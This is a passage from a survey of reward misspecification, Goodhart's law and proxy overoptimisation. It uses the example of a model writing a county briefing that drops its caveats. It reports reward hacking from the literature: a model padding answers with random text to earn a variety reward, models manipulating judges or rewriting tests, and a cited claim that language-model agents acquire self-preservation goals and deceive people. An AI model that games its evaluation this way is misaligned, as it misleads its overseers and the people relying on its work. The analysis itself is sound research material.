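The proof swaps unmeasured content for measured content. Suppose the proxy rewards coverage but not candour, the two-page limit is the shared resource, and training has converged on a two-page briefing with three sentences about the weaknesses of the trials. Deleting one of those sentences makes room to describe another trial. Coverage rises and the score doesn't fall for the lost candour, so the new briefing scores higher. The original briefing therefore wasn't the highest-scoring one, and training had not finished. The same argument applies to the remaining sentences until none are left.

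This is not always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome may still be optimal, and if the director cared very little about candour, the briefing without caveats could be the one she wanted. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes her utility below any given level. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns help to produce the first condition, because each further gain in coverage is worth less while the candour it displaces is worth at least as much as before. When the conditions hold, neither a better optimisation algorithm nor a different choice of named attributes prevents the loss.

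A two-page briefing probably doesn't meet the second condition, since the number of caveats can't fall below zero. An agent that controls the county's budget could do more damage to whatever its objective omits.

Harm can also follow a period of real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, and that optimisation raises the first pair evenly while lowering the second evenly. Total value rises from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the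 others are zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so the designers cannot tell from the proxy when to stop.

### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first forbids the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Any change in utility must then come from the attributes the proxy includes, so a suitable proxy rises exactly when utility does. For the briefing, this would mean making a draft more readable without altering its candour. This is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed.

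The second remedy is to revise the proxy as work proceeds. At regular intervals the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, and the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, which means that it gives up omitted attributes only as far as this helps the named ones. The person can then make steady gains by naming the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

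sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is the utility gained per unit of the shared resource. In the effort example, suppose the writer spends nine units on coverage and one on candour, for a value of 4. More effort adds value at a rate of 1/6 per unit for coverage and 1/2 per unit for candour. The director should reward candour alone until the split is even and the value reaches 4.47. If she leaves the reward unchanged after that, all the effort goes to candour and the value falls to 3.16. The robot must therefore work slowly enough for her to change the reward in time.

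Combining the remedies works even better. If the person always names the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest fixed, the process converges on the best possible state, assuming the usual diminishing returns.

Both remedies assume that a person observes the whole state and knows how much she would gain from a change in each attribute. Her only handicap is that she can't put all the attributes into one proxy. This fits a goal that is too long to write down but easy to recognise. But a director who can't tell a candid briefing from one that only sounds candid won't know when to switch the reward.

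### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts almost never do. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Several of the reasons for such gaps have counterparts in machine learning.

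| Why a contract has gaps | Counterpart in a reward | In the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The designer overlooks a side effect | No penalty for relying on a retracted trial |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much | Listing every fair way to discuss costs would take weeks |
| A court could not verify the term | No known method can learn the reward | "Leaves the director better able to decide" |
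| The parties plan to renegotiate | The developers plan to revise the reward | Add a check for caveats after the first drafts |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward. Sometimes that means omitting or weakening a reward that is easy to provide. A self-driving car is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for letting other drivers merge, and a strong reward for speed would outweigh an unreliable reward for cooperation. For the same reason, the director may get a better briefing if she doesn't reward the number of citations, even though a program can count them.

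Another approach from economics is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the agent receives everything the work earns. Fast-food companies do something similar when they franchise restaurants. Franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee who cuts corners to increase this month's sales also damages her own business. The equivalent for a model is a reward based on the wider results of its work. For the briefing, those are the county's results, which arrive years later and only once.

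Human contracts leave things out, but they still work because other institutions fill the gaps. If a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and a vase appears in her path, she will walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she would feel guilty and could lose money, her job or her reputation. A robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI that can consult norms from outside its reward function, as the worker does.

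Language models have an advantage over the robot because they have read a great deal about such norms. But a model can learn a norm from text and then stop following it during training. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for correct final answers to mathematics problems and for varied responses. It learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which increased the variety. When the researchers tried reducing the variety reward for responses that had little to do with the question, the model switched to random text that was superficially related to it. The padding did not occur when a reward model judged the whole response.

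### Is neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI and make a broader claim. They argue that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. It behaves as though each quality had this weight:

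λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Here wᵢ is the quality's true importance, rᵢ is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of what the principal values. The agent weights each omitted quality at only 1 − λ of its true importance, and each covered quality at a larger fraction. Since the budget is fixed and returns diminish, effort moves away from the omitted qualities, and the result is worse than the best possible one.

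Neglect can be inevitable and still be mild. If the two parts of the briefing matter equally and the reward gives coverage its true weight, the model yields these results:

| λ | Effort on coverage | Effort on candour | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At λ = 0.5 the writer cuts effort on candour by 60%, but the briefing loses only about 5% of its value. The size of λ therefore matters in practice, and Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing what a model does under evaluation with what it does otherwise.

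The claim about "any" agent also needs a stronger assumption than the title suggests. Wang and Huang say that the evaluation must have fewer dimensions than the work has qualities, but their proof uses a different condition, that the omitted qualities have no weight in the reward. For example, the score √a + √b is a single number for two qualities, yet maximising it produces the ideal even split. Wang and Huang reply to this kind of objection that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback. It's true that a low score doesn't show which quality was poor, but training doesn't require that information if the score rises only when the total value does. The theorem therefore covers qualities that the evaluator misses completely. An evaluator of open-ended work probably does miss some, but this has to be established case by case.

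Wang and Huang's main practical addition is a distortion index, which divides the agent's effective weight on a quality by the quality's true importance. A reward model, unlike an employer's private impressions, can be inspected, so developers could estimate the index before release and predict which qualities the agent will overdo. Length is a likely candidate, since *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models trained partly with rule-based rewards.

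The index is more useful for comparing qualities than for judging one alone. Wang and Huang state that an index above 1 means a quality receives too much effort, but its effort also depends on the indices of the other qualities. Suppose three equally important qualities with square-root returns have indices of 3, 1.1 and 0.5. The quality with an index of 1.1 receives about 12% of the effort, when it should receive one third.

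Even a reward that covers every part of a task can lead a model to neglect some of them. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that when several legitimate rewards are added together, a model may drift towards whichever is easiest to earn. In its opening example, a small language model receives one reward for solving mathematics problems correctly and another for keeping its answers short. Writing a short answer is much easier than finding a correct one, so the model may favour brevity over correctness.

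Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent used search results properly in a calculation. If every pair matters, 5 tools create at least 15 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. An evaluation team that can check three qualities per tool could cover all 15 with 5 tools, but only 60 of the 210 with 20 tools. The counting is sound, but the result of one test of the final output can depend on many of these interactions, even if nobody has listed them. The argument is therefore strongest for work like the briefing, whose final output is hard to test.

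### From employees to models

The distortion also affects a model in training, because Baker's result holds for agents who are indifferent to risk and the effort example doesn't depend on a wage. Much of the economic theory about how large a bonus should be depends on the worker's dislike of effort and risk. That part doesn't apply to a model, which earns no wage and gives up no leisure.

The idea of a shared budget partly applies to AI models. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) treats the computing that a model may use on an answer as its budget, and lets the reward depend on coarser features than the ones the designer cares about. In this setup, no reward can produce certain outputs, even with a larger budget. The briefing's page limit is also a budget, since more words on coverage leave fewer for candour. But a model that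 learns to read trials more carefully may improve at both. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce neglect of the unmeasured part. A strong reward for the measured part may then help, as it does for teachers whose activities support each other.

Weak incentives work differently in training than in employment. An employee offered half the bonus works less for it, because she weighs the money against the effort. Training that simply maximises average reward makes no such comparison, so halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The closest equivalent of a small bonus is to optimise less, either by stopping training early or by penalising the model for moving away from its reference policy, which is how it behaved before this training. Whatever the reference policy already does well corresponds to the contractor's willingness to work for a fixed fee. Light training may preserve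 candid caveats if the model already writes them, but it won't add them if the model doesn't.

Researchers disagree about whether a model resembles an employee with interests of its own. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no inherent values, so a conflict with its principal can arise only because nobody can specify the objective completely. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people to pursue them. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning, rejects the comparison between reward and pay. It argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the model doesn't come to value the reward itself. Redwood Research,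 an AI safety organisation, similarly describes training as selecting patterns of thought by the consequences of the behaviour they cause.

Training can erode unmeasured qualities whether or not the model wants a high score. For example, if briefings with fewer caveats score higher, training makes them more common. But training can act only on responses that the model produces, and it doesn't select against an unmeasured quality that doesn't lower the score, such as a polite tone. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, complete optimisation drives unmeasured qualities to their minimum, but a real training run may stop well before that point.

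Motives matter more for strategic behaviour. An employee might hide a problem so that her manager doesn't change the bonus scheme, and a model that cared about its reward might do the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether trained models seek reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the others into a separate job. This may be easier to do with models than with people, because developers can copy a model and give each copy a different objective. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that, under certain conditions, combining the outputs of several copies produces results that no single reward could, and they illustrate this with GPT models that compile lists of references. For the briefing, one copy could be trained with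 a strong reward for finding trials and checking figures, while another, with much lighter training, assesses how far to trust them. The work of both copies would still have to fit in two pages, and someone would have to decide how much space to give the caveats.

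## How far can a correlated proxy be optimised before real performance falls?

A model that judges how far to trust the trials may need less training against its proxy than one that checks figures, but how much less depends on how the proxy's errors change as scores rise. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation, in writing about British monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control.

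The law doesn't specify how much optimisation pressure is too much, or how bad the result will be. Since 2022, researchers have proved several precise versions of it, with different definitions of failure: the proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly, true performance peaks and then falls, or the trained model ends up worse than the model it started from.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the strictest standard. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

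J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Two rewards are unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies the same way, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected value. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are no other unhackable pairs over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random.

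A proxy can fail this test even if it ranks every individual briefing correctly:

| Briefing | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always writes B earns a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.3. A policy that writes A 45% of the time and C otherwise earns 0.45 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy, although its true reward is lower.

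The general reason that optimising a proxy can lower real performance is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so each reward increases in a particular direction. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. This requires only that the set of policies has room for small steps in every direction. Limiting training to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set has room too.

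A model limited to a finite list of policies can't change its behaviour in small steps. If it must always write A, always write B or always write C, a proxy that gives A a score of 1 and the others 0 is unhackable, even though it can't tell B from C. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has a proxy of this kind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem slightly by requiring that the policies' points do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The exception for finite sets may help a developer choosing among a few finished models, but it doesn't cover training, which adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously.

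The definition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues emphasise that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, because training may never make the harmful switch. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy.

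### Why performance turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines the path that training takes through the possible policies. In the small environments it studies, the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, which runs straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face and then continues along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both. After the turn, the path no longer points in the proxy's direction and may reduce the true reward.

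Suppose we can add up to nine sentences to a draft, c to improve coverage and d to improve candour. The true value is c + 2d, but the proxy is 2c + d. Unlike the proxies in the last section, this one includes both qualities but weights them wrongly. Steepest ascent adds two coverage sentences for each candour sentence until the draft is full, at c = 6 and d = 3. The proxy is then 15 and the true value is 12. Raising the proxy further requires replacing candour sentences with coverage sentences. Replacing all three raises the proxy to 18 but lowers the true value to 9.

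To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, decision trees and random environments, together with pairs of true and proxy rewards with various angles between them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, and the fall was more likely when the angle was large. Because the environments and rewards were artificial, we can't infer the rate for language models from this result.

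They also derive a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop when

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, θ is about 37 degrees and ‖R‖ is √5, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance while the page is filling up, but only 0.71 afterwards. The rule therefore stops training at exactly the right point.

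The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could fall. If the true value had been 3c + 2d, which is within 37 degrees of the proxy, training past that point would have raised it from 24 to 27. The designer also has to know θ. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

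### Choosing the best of a thousand briefings

Developers can also optimise a proxy without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses, a reward model scores them and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls this perhaps the most widely used way to improve a model's outputs at the time of use.

Suppose that each briefing has true quality V and that its score is U = V + X, where X is an error independent of V. Let V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a briefing with score u:

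E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

On average, half of a high score is therefore luck. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning briefing scores about 4.6 (3.24 × √2) on average, and its true quality averages about 2.3.

Optimisation pressure is often measured as KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each response:

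KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π₀ is the reference policy. For best-of-n this comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.)

| Briefings written | KL divergence (nats) | Score of the winner | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

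The score is always double the briefing's true quality, but more selection still produces better briefings. The director would be right to choose the briefing that scored 4.6, even though its true quality is lower. Independent normal error makes the proxy overstate the performance of whatever is selected, but it can't make true performance fall as selection increases.

### Errors with heavy tails

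The result changes greatly if very large errors are more common. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. Its standard deviation is 0.87, which is smaller than the normal error's, and the score correlates better with quality, at 0.76 instead of 0.71. Yet the best-scoring briefing of 1,000 has a quality of about 0.4 on average, despite a score of about 14. With a million briefings, that average falls to about 0.04.

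With this error, a very high score usually comes from one enormous mistake by the scorer, whereas with normal errors it usually combines good quality with good luck. The winner is then the briefing with the largest mistake and is otherwise ordinary. As n grows, the winner's quality rises at first, then falls back towards the average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x rises, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. They model optimisation as accepting any response that scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of accepted responses returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. If the error's tail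 is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

Developers often penalise a model for KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep it where the proxy is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve any average score with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. In the example, an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion briefings. A policy that produces such errors once in a thousand briefings, and otherwise behaves normally, raises the average score by about 15. Its KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, and its average quality is unchanged.

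It's unclear whether this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, then searching for texts with extreme scores. The score distributions looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found nothing like the mistakes in the example. However, both models were small, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward, but the cap won't help if bad briefings can reach it as easily as good ones.

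*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. It proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that this gap is independent of the goal. If the gap and the goal both have light tails, dependence between them does not change which kind of effect occurs. With a heavy-tailed gap, the paper gives an example in which overoptimisation occurs.

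In best-of-n selection, scoring errors that are independent of quality can't make the chosen briefing worse than average, because a better briefing is always more likely to be chosen. The chosen briefing can be worse than average only if the errors favour bad briefings, as they would if the scorer overrated drafts that left out caveats.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies.

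With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly it bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so a developer who uses four times the ideal KL divergence loses the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted later results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β for best-of-n, so they withstood more optimisation. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

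The fall shows that their reward models had more wrong with them than independent normal error. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four Goodhart effects helps to explain what else could be wrong:

| Effect | Cause | In the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The winner of 1,000 drafts is half as good as its score |
| Extremal | The link between proxy and quality fails for unusual outputs | More detail helps up to a point, but the model writes far past it |
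| Causal | The proxy and quality share a cause, but raising the proxy does not raise quality | Well-informed briefings cite more studies, so the model adds citations |
| Adversarial | The policy manipulates the proxy | The model writes text intended to mislead its judge |

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to produce adversarial effects, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating judges and rewriting tests among the main types of reward hacking. The 2022 curves are therefore a poor guide to how capable agents will fail.

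Later studies have found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows. The answers to these problems are objectively right or wrong, so the fall can't be a quirk of a gold reward model. Accuracy kept improving when the scoring marked down options whose value was uncertain, a method called pessimism.

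*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who finds a peak therefore need not look for a higher one at a larger n.

KL divergence has proved less useful as a general measure of how much optimisation is safe. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, under one training method, a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed severe overoptimisation at a KL divergence that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

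Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the true quality of responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, about which a developer knows only the results of M comparisons. If p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given request, and K is the limit on KL divergence, then the average gain in quality is at most

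σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

In the earlier example with 1,000 briefings, the limit on K alone would allow a gain of 3.4, so the noisy score's gain of 2.3 is about two-thirds of the maximum. The second term caps the gain from optimisation at a level set by the data. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimising further risks following the proxy's errors.

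They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so this result alone doesn't settle the exact formula. With either logarithmic formula, returns to data diminish quickly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

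In all of these experiments, the researchers found the peak by looking at the gold score or the correct answers, and the director has neither. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal or measure the tail of the gap. They think harmful overoptimisation is plausibly the default, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. They are right that the proxy alone can't reveal the peak, but not knowing the tail is also a reason to doubt that harm is the default. A developer who can get reliable judgements on even a small sample can look for the peak during training.

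### Staying where the proxy works

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

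They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one ignores harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. It also sets a practical standard, since a developer whose trained model does worse than the reference policy should have kept the reference policy.

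The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy:

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

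Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Laidlaw and colleagues train on the proxy minus a penalty, λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty therefore weakens as the correlation r increases.

Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. The policy that turned a one-in-a-trillion error into a one-in-a-thousand event has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a χ² divergence of about a million, so the penalty is far larger than the 15 points the policy gains.

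The guarantee is very cautious because it covers every proxy with the same correlation. For the score with normal errors, where r is 0.71, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.32 when picking the best of 4 briefings and disappears above 12. The real gain from picking the best of 1,000 is 2.3. Someone who knows only the correlation can't tell this proxy from a dangerous one, so to be safe they must give up most of the improvement.

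For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare occupancy, which is how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Standard training compares the probabilities of individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time was similar to the reference policy by that standard measure, but it led to dangerous glucose levels. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response at a time.

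The table gives the median true reward in their tests, where higher is better. The language model's true reward came from a larger reward model.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
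| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty made the biggest difference for insulin, where it recovered most of the possible gain and the KL penalty recovered none. For the language model, its advantage was small. In the pandemic simulation, it prevented disaster but performed far worse than the policy trained on the true reward, perhaps because good pandemic policy differs too much from the reference policy. The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, using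 robust optimisation to look for a policy that does well in the worst case.

The director's developers could estimate r without measuring the quality of the trained model's briefings. They would ask experts to grade a sample of briefings from the reference model, then compare those grades with the proxy's scores. But if the experts share a bias, r measures the proxy's agreement with their biased grades, and the penalty protects the experts' opinion of the briefings rather than the briefings' quality.

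## What does learning theory say can be learned about success from limited feedback?

Experts can grade perhaps a few hundred of the reference model's briefings, but the trained model must write about trials and counties they didn't cover. Statistical learning theory studies how many examples an algorithm needs before its performance carries over to new cases.

The usual standard is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model it produces is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source as its examples. Suppose ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. If developers repeated the training many times with fresh examples, about 99% or more of the resulting models would write an unacceptable briefing for no more than 5% of requests. δ allows for an unlucky set of examples, and ε for the mistakes that remain after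 a typical set. A task is learnable in this sense if, for every choice of ε and δ, some finite number of examples is enough.

### Which errors more data can shrink

Let V(π) be the intended objective for a policy π, averaged over the requests that users will send. The best policy by this measure is π*, and training produces π̂. Three other policies help to explain the difference between them:

- π₁ has the highest proxy score on the requests that users will send.
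- π₂ has the highest proxy score on the kinds of request used in training.
- π₃ has the highest score according to the limited set of labels that the developers collected.

The regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy, then splits into four parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V(π₁)] + [V(π₁) − V(π₂)] + [V(π₂) − V(π₃)] + [V(π₃) − V(π̂)]

The table lists them in the same order.

| Part | Example | What reduces it |
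|---|---|---|
| Specification | Graders prefer a confident tone to a candid one | Labels that better reflect the intended objective |
| Distribution shift | Training covered falls, but users ask about vaccines | Examples of the new requests |
| Estimation | The best of 300 graded briefings happened to be long | More labels of the same kind |
| Optimisation | Training stops before the score reaches its maximum | More computing |

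Maier and colleagues use a similar breakdown from statistics that also includes approximation error, which arises when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the best policy. Larger models reduce this error. The optimisation term can be negative, although Maier and colleagues treat it as always zero or more. A model that stops short of the highest score on its training examples may do better on new ones, and the overoptimisation curves show that it may also do better by the intended objective.

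Only the estimation term reliably shrinks as developers collect more labels of the same kind. For training on human feedback, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. The proof assumes that the examples cover the relevant features of the responses and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, though human preferences may be more complicated.

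More labels don't reduce the specification term, just as more readers don't remove an error they all share. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true chance that a response is acceptable and s is a feature that graders reward for no good reason. In the paper's example with two possible responses, training lowers the share of acceptable responses, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

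Distribution shift is difficult because many rules fit the same training data. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them. Some photographs of insects on other backgrounds might correct this, but even a million more photographs of insects on leaves would not.

### Learning from examples of good work

Suppose the developers have no grades, only briefings that an expert wrote. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) asks what an algorithm can learn from them. Let r*(x, y) be 1 if response y to request x is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. r* is unknown but belongs to a known class R of candidate reward functions, such as all those a neural network of a certain size can compute. Each request may have a huge number of acceptable responses, and the model has to produce only one.

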